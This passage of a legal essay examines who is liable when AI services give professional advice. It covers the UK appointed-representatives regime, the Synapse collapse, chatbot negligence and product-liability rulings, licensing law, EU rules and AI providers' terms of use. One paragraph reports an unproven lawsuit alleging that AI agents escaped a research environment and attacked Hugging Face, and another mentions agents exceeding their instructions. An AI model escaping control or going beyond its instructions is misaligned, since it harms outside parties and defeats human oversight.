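Principals with many representatives will attract more complaints than small firms, so a fair comparison has to account for size. The FCA did this for some of its figures. Its comparison of supervisory cases used unadjusted averages per firm, but it measured complaints per £1 million of regulated revenue and compared firms in the same revenue band. Principals did worse in most bands, and the gap was often widest among the smallest firms, although small mortgage principals did better than their peers. The following year, in *Improvements to the Appointed Representatives regime* (2022), the FCA added that principals had more complaints and supervisory cases per pound of revenue in every market it had examined. Size alone therefore does not explain the gap, but the range of 50% to 400% should not be read as a size-adjusted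 estimate. The 61% is a raw share and would need to be compared with principals' share of all business.

Even after adjusting for revenue, principals may differ from other firms by selling riskier products or selling to customers who complain more. At that time, principals also reported complaints about themselves and their representatives as one total, so the FCA could not tell whose conduct had caused the complaints. The comparison group was other licensed firms, which answer for their own staff, so the figures suggest that answering for outsiders works less well than answering for employees. They don't show how customers would have fared if the representatives had operated with no responsible firm behind them, which is the comparison closest to direct access.

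### Why principals failed to supervise

The FCA's explanation was that many principals did not understand what they had taken on, checked representatives poorly before appointing them and paid too little attention afterwards. *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime through greater use of data* (2023) describes one principal that appointed an introducer, a representative that only refers customers and passes on promotions, although one of the introducer's directors had recently gone to prison for fraud. It also reports data that the FCA collected from a sample of principals in 2021, 38% of which checked criminal records only when they first appointed a representative.

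Some principals also lacked the means to pay. Most held adequate professional indemnity insurance, but a minority had only partial cover or relied on policies that their representatives had bought. The FCA also found policies that did not cover representatives at all. A principal could also be much smaller than its representative. A small principal may depend on the representative for income, which makes it reluctant to object, and may be unable to compensate customers if the representative fails.

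Customers could also have no one to claim against, even when they had dealt with a business on the official register. If a representative did something that the principal had not accepted responsibility for, the Financial Ombudsman Service could not hear a complaint against the principal, as Gregory (2026) explains in *HM Treasury consults on the Appointed Representative Regime*. An AI service could leave the same gap if a licensed firm accepted responsibility for a chatbot's answers about billing but the chatbot also advised a patient about her dose.

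The best-known representative was Greensill Capital Securities, part of a finance group that collapsed in 2021. Its principal was Mirabella Advisers. The FCA put investors' direct losses from Greensill's failure at around £1 billion, a figure that covers far more than the business Mirabella had accepted responsibility for. The case raised the question of how much a principal must oversee when part of a representative's work is unregulated.

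### The 2022 rules and their results

New rules took effect on 8 December 2022. They left the principal's legal responsibility as it was and spelled out the work that went with it. A principal now has to:

- tell the FCA about a new representative 30 days before the appointment takes effect (the FCA had first proposed 60);
- review each representative's business, finances and senior managers every year;
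- report complaints and revenue for each representative separately;
- reconsider its oversight when a representative grows quickly;
- assess its own compliance in a document that its governing body signs every year.

The FCA stepped up its supervision at the same time. Between July 2022 and August 2023, its interventions led principals to drop more than 1,300 representatives, and 12 firms applied for formal restrictions on their own business. Compliance was uneven. The law firm DWF, in *The FCA has issued its findings on how Principal firms were embedding* (2024), describes an FCA review that found tick-box assessments, too few skilled staff, and principals that relied on representatives' own declarations without checking them.

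The FCA has since tracked complaints per £1 million of regulated revenue.

| Type of firm | Principals, 2021 | Other firms, 2021 | Principals, 2024 | Other firms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General insurance intermediaries | 118.2 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 |
| Mortgage intermediaries | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Financial advisers and intermediaries | 3.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

In general insurance, principals went from having twice as many complaints as other firms to having about a fifth fewer, mostly because their own complaints fell. In mortgages, they came to have as many complaints as other firms. Among advisers, the gap grew much wider, and by 2024 principals had more than five times as many complaints as their peers. The FCA thinks a likely cause is a surge in complaints about ongoing advice services, concentrated among larger firms.

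Large principals produced most of the improvement in insurance and mortgages. Insurance principals with less than £200,000 in revenue received 864 complaints per £1 million in 2024, compared with 45 for other firms of that size. The rate for these small principals varies widely from year to year (it was 77 in 2022) because a few complaints can change it sharply, but it was higher than their peers' rate in every year from 2020 to 2024.

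The rules applied to all principals at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and complaints are an imperfect measure of harm. Still, a change in liability cannot explain the improvement in the insurance figures, because principals were just as liable in 2021, when their record was poor, as in 2024, when it was better. If the reforms caused the improvement, they did so through supervision, reporting and the removal of weak representatives.

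The government decided that this was not enough, and in February 2026 HM Treasury consulted on changes to the legislation (*The Appointed Representatives Regime*, 2026). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (*Appointed representatives*), firms would need specific permission from the FCA before appointing a representative, and the rules that make senior managers personally accountable would extend to representatives. The ombudsman could also hear complaints directly against representatives. *Appointed Representatives* (Simmonds, Pervez and Simpson, 2026) specifies that this would cover conduct for which the principal had not accepted responsibility, which would give customers otherwise left without redress someone to claim against.

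However, a right to complain is worth little if the business has no money, and the accountancy firm Buzzacott notes in *HM Treasury consultation launched as Appointed Representatives regime is under review* that the proposals include no new capital requirements for representatives. The market has also become more concentrated, going from about 40,000 representatives under 3,600 principals in 2021 to about 34,000 under 2,400 by 2026, according to Freeths' *HM Treasury unveils landmark overhaul of the Appointed Representatives Regime*.

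### Synapse and the missing records

British customers could at least look up which firm had vouched for a representative. In May 2024, customers of several American savings and payment apps discovered that their money depended on Synapse Financial Technologies, a company most of them had never heard of. Synapse connected apps such as Yotta and Juno, which were not banks, to the banks that held customers' money. The apps told customers that federal deposit insurance protected their money, and the banks were insured.

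The weak point was the record of how much money belonged to each customer. A partner bank typically kept many app customers' money in a few pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger that divided each pool among them. If a bank held $10 million for 5,000 people, its books might show the total but not who those people were or how much each of them owned. Synapse also moved money between banks, so a customer's savings could be at a different bank than she thought.

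Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and a planned sale of its business fell through in May. It then cut off access to a system that its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, used to process transactions and see account information. Evolve froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million, some of them for many months.

Jelena McWilliams, the bankruptcy trustee and a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), tried to reconcile the ledger with the money the banks held. She told the court in June 2024 that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. The estate could not afford a forensic investigation, and the banks disagreed about which of them had held the missing funds. When Evolve announced its payments, many people received a small fraction of their savings. Yotta told CNBC in November 2024 that 13,725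 of its customers had deposited $64.9 million and were being offered $11.8 million.

Deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall, because it pays out when an insured bank fails, and no bank had failed. Synapse had failed, but it was neither a bank nor insured. Customers could try to sue the apps, the banks or the bankrupt estate, but first they needed to know who had lost the money, and the records that should have shown this conflicted.

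In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks holding such pooled accounts should keep records of each owner, reconcile them daily and have uninterrupted access to any records another company kept for them. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, brought a case against Synapse for failing to keep adequate records and sought a penalty of one dollar. Synapse had no money to pay, but a penalty of any size would allow the bureau to compensate victims from a fund of other companies' fines.

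Synapse's collapse is relevant to how an injured person can prove what went wrong. It is not evidence about whether liability makes an adviser more careful, because Synapse held money and did not give advice. If a clinic relies on a software supplier to store the prompts, the patient data and the model's replies, and that supplier goes bankrupt or closes the clinic's account, the clinic may be unable to show why a patient stayed on a dangerous dose. The clinic would still be liable, but neither the patient nor the clinic's insurer could easily establish what had happened or recover the loss from the company at fault.

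### When responsibility worked in practice

The most encouraging figures in these records come from large insurance principals after 2022. These firms had staff to monitor their representatives, a regulator that received data on each one, and the power to drop those that misbehaved. An AI intermediary can have all of these, and it can also monitor conversations more closely than a principal can. A principal learns about a sales conversation from a file note or an undercover visit, whereas an AI service can keep every exchange and search them all for a known fault.

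A firm built around a single AI model has less power over its supplier than a principal has over its representatives. A principal with hundreds of representatives can dismiss one and carry on, but the firm would have to replace the core of its service. Unlike the principal, it also cannot question the model's makers about every doubtful case. The regulatory hosts are the closest cautionary example. If a licensed firm contributed little except its licence while an AI company designed and ran the service, the licensed firm would be liable for work it lacked the staff to understand and the independence to stop.

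Money to cover harm has to be in place before the harm occurs, in a form that covers the actual activity. British principals with the wrong insurance and Americans with insured banks were surprised to find that their protection applied to a different event. For an AI service, the equivalent check is whether the policy pays when the model made the decision and no professional reviewed it, and whether it pays for many similar claims at once. Coverage for many similar claims matters more for AI than it did for the 35,000 representatives, because each of them made separate mistakes.

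## Who the law holds responsible on each route

A British statute makes a principal responsible for its representatives. Britain, the EU and the United States have no equally general rule for AI services, so an injured person has to sue under older law on carelessness, defective products or false statements. Courts have begun to apply that law to chatbots, but mostly in preliminary rulings, and several of the best-known cases are still only allegations.

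### Claims against the company behind a chatbot

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused her loss. Whether there is a duty depends partly on the kind of loss. Manufacturers have long owed users a duty not to injure them through carelessness. But in English law, someone who loses only money by relying on advice usually has to show that the adviser took responsibility for it. In the leading case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank escaped liability for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A chatbot's terms of use may have a similar effect, subject to consumer law on unfair terms. A user who falls ill after following a chatbot's advice therefore has a better claim than one who loses her pension the same way.

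Developers can also argue that nobody could have predicted the particular error. Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for a machine that fails depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took, and that autonomous AI makes risks harder to foresee. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a company that deploys an AI agent cannot use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened, and there are public reports of agents exceeding their instructions. This stricter view seems right for advice, because it is common knowledge that chatbots sometimes give wrong answers about drugs, even though nobody can predict which patient will get a wrong answer about her potassium.

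It is less clear what a careful developer would have done. Courts judge doctors by the practice of their profession, as the law review article *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* explains, but developers have no comparable settled practice. California has at least removed one defence. Its 2025 statute AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

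Product liability avoids part of this problem because it focuses on the product instead of the maker's conduct. American courts test for a defective design in two main ways. They consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. For the patient on lisinopril, the alternative might be a chatbot that asks for recent blood results before it answers. Both tests apply only if the chatbot is a product, which companies have disputed.

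*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the best-known American ruling on that point. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, product liability and the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

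The court decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the case then settled. No jury therefore decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Other courts can follow the court's reasoning but do not have to.

Character.AI also shows how quickly a developer can become a poor source of compensation. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debts and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The company blamed high development costs, among other things, and several families had sued it. Anyone with an unpaid claim now has to compete with its other creditors, so a claim against a second,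 richer company such as Google is worth much more, even if it is harder to prove.

Governments can sue developers too, and they don't need a licensing regime to do so. In mid-November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models, missed signs of the escape and misled the public about its controls. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

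Although the suit has little to do with advice to users, it is relevant because the alleged harm occurred before any customer had the models. No intermediary, such as a clinic or law firm, stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face, so if only intermediaries could be liable, there would have been no one to sue.

### When a chatbot's words count as the company's own

German courts have gone furthest in treating AI output as a statement by the company that offers it. The Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a Google model writes for some searches. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publishing house together with the German word for a scam. The overview for that search began with "Yes", described dishonest practices and linked the publisher to another business, although none of the pages it cited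 made that connection.

Under German law, a search engine normally has to act on other people's content only after someone has told it of an obvious violation. The court refused Google this protection because Google's model had composed new statements, only Google could influence the algorithm, and Google could have compared the summary with its sources. Google was liable even though users could check the links, just as newspapers are liable for what their front pages claim even though readers often read no further. The court also reasoned that a ruling for Google would leave a gap in protection, because the publisher could not sue the cited websites for something they had never written.

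The court granted an interim injunction, enforceable by fines of up to €250,000 per breach, but rejected a few of the publisher's requests and awarded no damages. It did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained and Google had still not checked. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

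The case does not show whether the threat of liability made the summaries more accurate. By the time of the judgment, searches were producing new overviews that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business. But Google attributed the disappearance of the old text to a revision by machine learning, and it is unclear from the judgment whether the publisher's complaint played a part.

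Other German courts have reached similar results under different laws. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for the false claim that an association received government money. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds that a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and sees the rulings as converging. The rulings agree on who made the statement, but the claimants were people or businesses that the AI had described falsely, not users who had followed bad advice. A patient given a wrong answer about her tablets would still need to prove a duty of care or a defective product.

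A court in the US state of Georgia took a different approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, ruling for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. The claimants in the two cases sought different remedies, which explains some of the contrast. Walters wanted damages, which required proof of fault, whereas a German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without that proof. Google's overview, unlike ChatGPT, also carried no notice that it might be unreliable.

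Businesses have had less success in distancing themselves from chatbots on their own websites. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm heard a case against Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had wrongly described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in aesthetic medicine. According to the German law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, whatever data they were based on. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court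 of Justice.

The Hamm case comes closest to the intermediary route, since a medical business had to answer for a chatbot that patients used. But the case was about advertising, so the court did not have to decide whether the chatbot's medical advice met the standard of care.

### Licensing law as a limit on direct access

Most American states forbid people to practise law or medicine without a licence. Such rules could stop a developer from giving some kinds of advice, even if the advice is good and harms nobody. Whether they apply depends largely on whether offering software that responds to one person's circumstances counts as practising a profession or only as publishing information. In British finance, a statutory list of regulated activities has a similar role.

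Long before chatbots, courts had to decide whether selling legal software counted as practising law. *In re Reynoso* (2007) concerned a website that turned customers' answers into bankruptcy papers and chose which legal exemptions to claim. A federal appeals court held that its seller had practised law without a licence. A Texas court had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 about a program for writing wills and contracts. Within months, the state legislature exempted software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then vacated the ruling. A chatbot that drafts a motion from a user's own facts resembles the bankruptcy software more than a printed form, but a legislature can change the law quickly. A state can also agree not to enforce its licensing rules against a particular service, as Utah has done for AI prescribing.

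These rules are hard for private parties to enforce. A law firm sued DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm could not show it had lost anything. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later took action against the company for advertising claims it could not support. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer. The order dealt with deceptive claims and did not settle whether the software had practised law.

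Nippon Life Insurance Company of America may avoid the problem of showing a loss. In March 2026 it sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim with the insurer turned to ChatGPT, dismissed her lawyer and used the chatbot's drafts to try to reopen the case. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of unlicensed practice of law, interference with the settlement and abuse of process, and wants compensation for the cost of responding to the filings. DLA Piper reviewed the field in June 2026 and described claims of unauthorised practice of law or medicine through chatbots as the closest American parallels to the Hamm case. It knew of no similar case decided by an American court.

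The claimant in the Nippon Life case is the user's opponent. If the theory succeeds, a developer could owe money to people who never used its product. The user herself might have no claim if she got the help she asked for.

Some states have written rules specifically for AI in health care. They affect the two routes differently.

| State law | Direct access | Use by licensed professionals |
|---|---|---|
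| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public; fines of up to $10,000 per violation | AI may help with administration and supporting tasks but may not conduct therapy |
| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Companies may not offer or advertise AI as able to provide mental health care; fines of up to $15,000 per violation | AI may help with administrative tasks only |
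| California, AB 489 (in force since January 2026) | An AI product may not imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | The same ban on false impressions applies |

California's law bars a chatbot from posing as a doctor but still lets it discuss symptoms. Garcia had made a related complaint that one of the chatbots presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. Illinois and Nevada go further by also restricting the intermediary route, even when the intermediary takes responsibility for the result. In Illinois, for example, a licensed psychologist cannot let an AI conduct sessions, even if the practice is well insured and willing to accept liability.

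*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* supports using the existing professional framework but finds discipline a poor fit for AI. Licensing can establish competence before advice begins, and the article proposes licensing the system itself where no professional supervises it. But discipline works by threatening a person's livelihood, and a board's reprimand will not make an AI system more careful. The board therefore needs someone else to discipline, and a licensed firm fills that role, provided that it can alter or withdraw the system.

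### What a firm owes when AI does the work

The law usually holds a firm responsible for its staff through vicarious liability. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer itself was careful. This does not transfer neatly to AI, because software is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which the firm would be liable. A clinic is liable if its nurse negligently misreads a potassium result, but if an AI system misreads it, the patient has to show that the clinic or another company was negligent.

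A non-delegable duty comes closer to what she needs. A professional or organisation can pay someone else to perform such a duty but remains responsible for it. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court applied it to a school whose pupil was seriously injured during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Court of Appeal extended the reasoning to a dental practice in *Hughes v Rattan* (2022). The owner was responsible for treatment by self-employed dentists because the patient had entrusted her care to the practice and had no control over how it arranged the work.

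A clinic that hands renewals to an AI supplier is in much the same position as that dental practice. It could hardly send the patient to complain to a software company she never chose. But a non-delegable duty makes the clinic liable only if somebody was careless, and a system can fail even when everyone was careful. Suppose the clinic picked a well-tested model, checked a sample of renewals every week and had no warning of a fault. The patient may lose if the court asks whether the clinic ran its system carefully, but she wins if it asks whether a competent prescriber would have renewed the tablets with that potassium result.

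Courts have not yet firmly chosen between these approaches for AI. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who would hold the maker of a diagnostic device to the standard of the physician it replaces. That standard favours judging the output. It suits a firm that sells a finished service, because the client has paid for competent work and cannot see how the system produces it. It would also bring the firm closer to strict liability, with the effects on price and supply that economists predict.

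Rulings are clearest where a human professional signed the work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then defended it. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London referred lawyers to their regulators for similar conduct. Both courts applied lawyers' existing duties to check what they put before a judge, and neither penalized the tool's developer. The lawyers owed these duties to the court, though, so a client who lost a case over an invented citation would have to bring a separate negligence claim.

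### The learned intermediary doctrine

In American product liability law, the learned intermediary doctrine can shield a manufacturer when a professional stands between it and the user. The maker of a prescription drug has a duty to warn of the drug's risks, but it usually fulfils that duty by warning the doctor. A federal appeals court gave the doctrine its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks and benefits for her, and can explain them in words she understands. If the maker of lisinopril warns doctors that the drug can raise potassium levels and a doctor ignores the warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

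The developer of an AI tool for doctors could make the same argument if it warned doctors that the tool sometimes overlooks missing laboratory results and left them to protect their patients. But the doctrine deals with warnings, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective or that the developer made a false promise about the tool's accuracy. The argument is also weak if the developer knows that doctors approve the tool's suggestions too quickly to notice a problem. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires a direct warning to patients when the manufacturer has reason to know that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

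The learned intermediary doctrine loses its justification when the AI acts without a doctor. Mass vaccination is the nearest precedent. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic gave polio vaccine to a baby whom no doctor had assessed, and the baby developed polio. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached the parents, because it knew that clinics gave the vaccine without individual medical judgment. A developer that sells an autonomous prescribing system also knows that its product will be used without a doctor assessing each patient.

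The licensed firm cannot simply take the doctor's place as the intermediary, because the doctrine relies on someone weighing the risk for each particular patient, and a firm that knows the average error rate has not done that. The firm can still act on a warning, since it can read technical material and change its procedures, which most patients cannot do. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought the machine as well as the surgeon who used it. On that reasoning, a developer would owe the firm its own warning, and giving that warning would not automatically end the developer's duty to patients.

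Autonomous prescribing also creates a problem for drug companies, whose warnings are addressed to clinicians. If no clinician reads them, a patient could argue that the company never warned a learned intermediary. An AI system may have processed the whole label, but a court would have to decide whether that counts as warning a professional. Law and finance have no exact counterpart to the learned intermediary doctrine. The general rule there is looser, and a supplier may sometimes rely on an informed business customer to pass a warning on, if that reliance is reasonable.

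### Europe's new rules

The EU divides the subject between the AI Act, which sets duties that regulators enforce, and liability law, which compensates injured people. Article 25 of the AI Act lists three ways in which a deployer or other business can become the "provider" of a high-risk system and take on the provider's much heavier duties, such as risk management and technical documentation:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
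- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for intermediaries. If a company sets up a general chatbot to recommend drug doses, the result may be a medical device that needs outside certification, which would make it a high-risk system and the company its provider. The original provider loses that status for the new system but must supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use. It can therefore reduce its duties by banning medical use in its terms. It keeps separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, including documentation for businesses that build on it.

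This approach regulates a model according to its use, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper argues that rules for a general-purpose model tend to be broad but shallow, because the risks of a children's story and a legal document have little in common. The high-risk list covers the three fields unevenly. It includes credit scoring of individuals, pricing of life and health insurance, and AI that helps judges, but not ordinary legal advice to clients or investment advice. EU lawmakers also agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

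Becoming a provider under the AI Act does not by itself make a business liable to an injured person. The Munich court called Google a provider but decided the case under ordinary German law, because the Act gives individuals only the right to complain to a supervisory authority and does not affect their other remedies.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI. This affects intermediaries most, because claims against professionals are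 usually about negligence.

The EU kept the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. The new text expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Blycha and colleagues note that the new text also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective.

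But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss, which sharply limits its use outside medicine. A patient injured by faulty software can claim under it. An investor who loses her savings or a tenant who misses a court deadline must instead claim in contract or negligence, which is easier if a firm owed them a duty.

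Even patients may face the argument that an AI system's wrong answer is information rather than a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice rather than the paper. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. Developers will compare a wrong answer about tablets to the horseradish column. Patients will reply that the software that composed the answer was defective, and that software is now a product. That argument looks stronger for a system built to choose doses than for a general chatbot.

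### A substitute or a second defendant

When a developer sells through an intermediary, the main effect on compensation is that an injured patient has another party to sue, while the developer remains liable for defects. Under the revised directive, she can claim against the maker of a finished product and against the maker of a defective component that the first company built into it. If both are liable, she can recover the whole amount from either. A clinic that merely uses the product is normally outside the directive, as the Court of Justice decided in 2011 in a case about a French hospital whose heated mattress had burned a patient. The clinic can still be liable under national law for the care it provides.

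American rulings support the same conclusion, though the evidence is thinner. The judge in *Garcia* allowed a claim against a component supplier alongside the claims against the company that ran the app. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), as Blycha and colleagues note, a federal judge let a rejected job applicant pursue the supplier of AI screening software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. That ruling was also preliminary, and the theory did not release the employers from their own duties under discrimination law. California's AB 316 applies to those who developed, modified or used the system, so it is not limited to one position in the chain.

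In some situations, the intermediary does replace the developer. Where the learned intermediary doctrine applies, it can defeat a patient's claim that the manufacturer failed to warn her. Article 25 moves a provider's regulatory duties to the business that repurposed the system. A developer can also argue that a professional's decision was so independent, or so reckless, that it broke the chain of causation. That argument is most convincing when a doctor examined the patient and overruled or misused the tool. It is weak when the AI system made the decision and the firm merely let it run, and this kind of service depends most on the developer's model being right.

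The value of a second defendant to an injured person depends on how the law divides the loss. Suppose a patient suffers $500,000 of harm, and a court finds the clinic 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The clinic is bankrupt and uninsured. If each defendant is liable for the whole loss, the patient can collect $500,000 from the developer. Many American states instead limit at least some defendants to their own share. If the developer is one of them, the patient can collect only $200,000. The companies can divide the loss differently between themselves by contract, but under the EU directive no contract term can take away the injured person's claim against the manufacturer.

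## What contracts and insurance policies promise

The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave customers to bear most of the cost of a wrong answer. Companies that build services on these models often use similar terms with their own customers. A licensed firm at the end of the chain can therefore owe a client the full loss and recover little of it from its suppliers, which makes the firm's insurance important.

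### What a consumer accepts

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, offer ChatGPT "as is". Users agree that they act on its answers at their own risk and will not treat them as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses and caps its liability for other losses at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the cap at the greater of $100 and six months' payments. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google's cap is the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees, and does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

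| Company | Cap for a free user | Cap for a user who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120 |
| Google | $200 | $240 |

If the patient on lisinopril suffered $500,000 of harm, even the highest of these caps would cover less than 0.05% of it. But the law limits when the caps apply. In Britain, a business cannot limit its liability to a consumer for death or injury that its negligence causes. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, does not let a company limit its liability for wilful injury, but courts there are more willing to uphold limits for ordinary carelessness. Someone who loses only money is more likely to be held to the cap. OpenAI's terms would not normally restrict a claim by a patient whose doctor consulted ChatGPT, because she never accepted them.

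The terms also make small claims harder to pursue. OpenAI's users must take disputes to a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they cannot join a class action. They can still use a small claims court, but few people would go to one over a few dollars.

Anthropic also asks consumers for an indemnity. If a user passes Claude's advice on to a relative, and the relative is harmed and sues Anthropic, the terms would make the user pay Anthropic's costs. A court might well refuse to enforce this term against a consumer. OpenAI asks only businesses for an indemnity.

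### Conditions on professional advice

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to offer tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The policies also forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, law, insurance and credit without human review.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review advice before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the power to change the advice and remains responsible for its accuracy. The customer must also disclose the use of AI. These rules cover drug doses, legal documents for an individual to file and recommendations to buy particular investments, but not general explanations of how a treatment or a law works. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that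 wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for a partial payment.

These conditions restrict intermediaries more than people who use the AI directly. A patient can ask ChatGPT about a prescription drug with no professional involved, but a licensed and insured firm whose AI renewed prescriptions for that drug without human review would probably break both companies' standard rules. OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners.

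OpenAI's earlier wording from October 2025 banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". Many users thought ChatGPT would stop discussing medical and legal problems, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. ChatGPT kept answering such questions, and *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The current rule is clearer because it applies to customers who build tools that advise others.

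OpenAI's marketing is harder to reconcile with its terms. Tom's Guide reports that when the company released GPT-5 in 2025, it presented ChatGPT as a place to get help with health questions. But its *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Even clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must not rely primarily on its output. The company's financial tools are "for informational purposes only". According to ConductAtlas, Google tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. An April 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred businesses from using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice.

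In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of ZwillGen defends part of this approach, arguing that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. That is reasonable for users who have seen clear warnings, but less persuasive if the company has also encouraged them to bring the chatbot their health problems. A court could consider both the warnings and the encouragement.

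### What a business customer can recover

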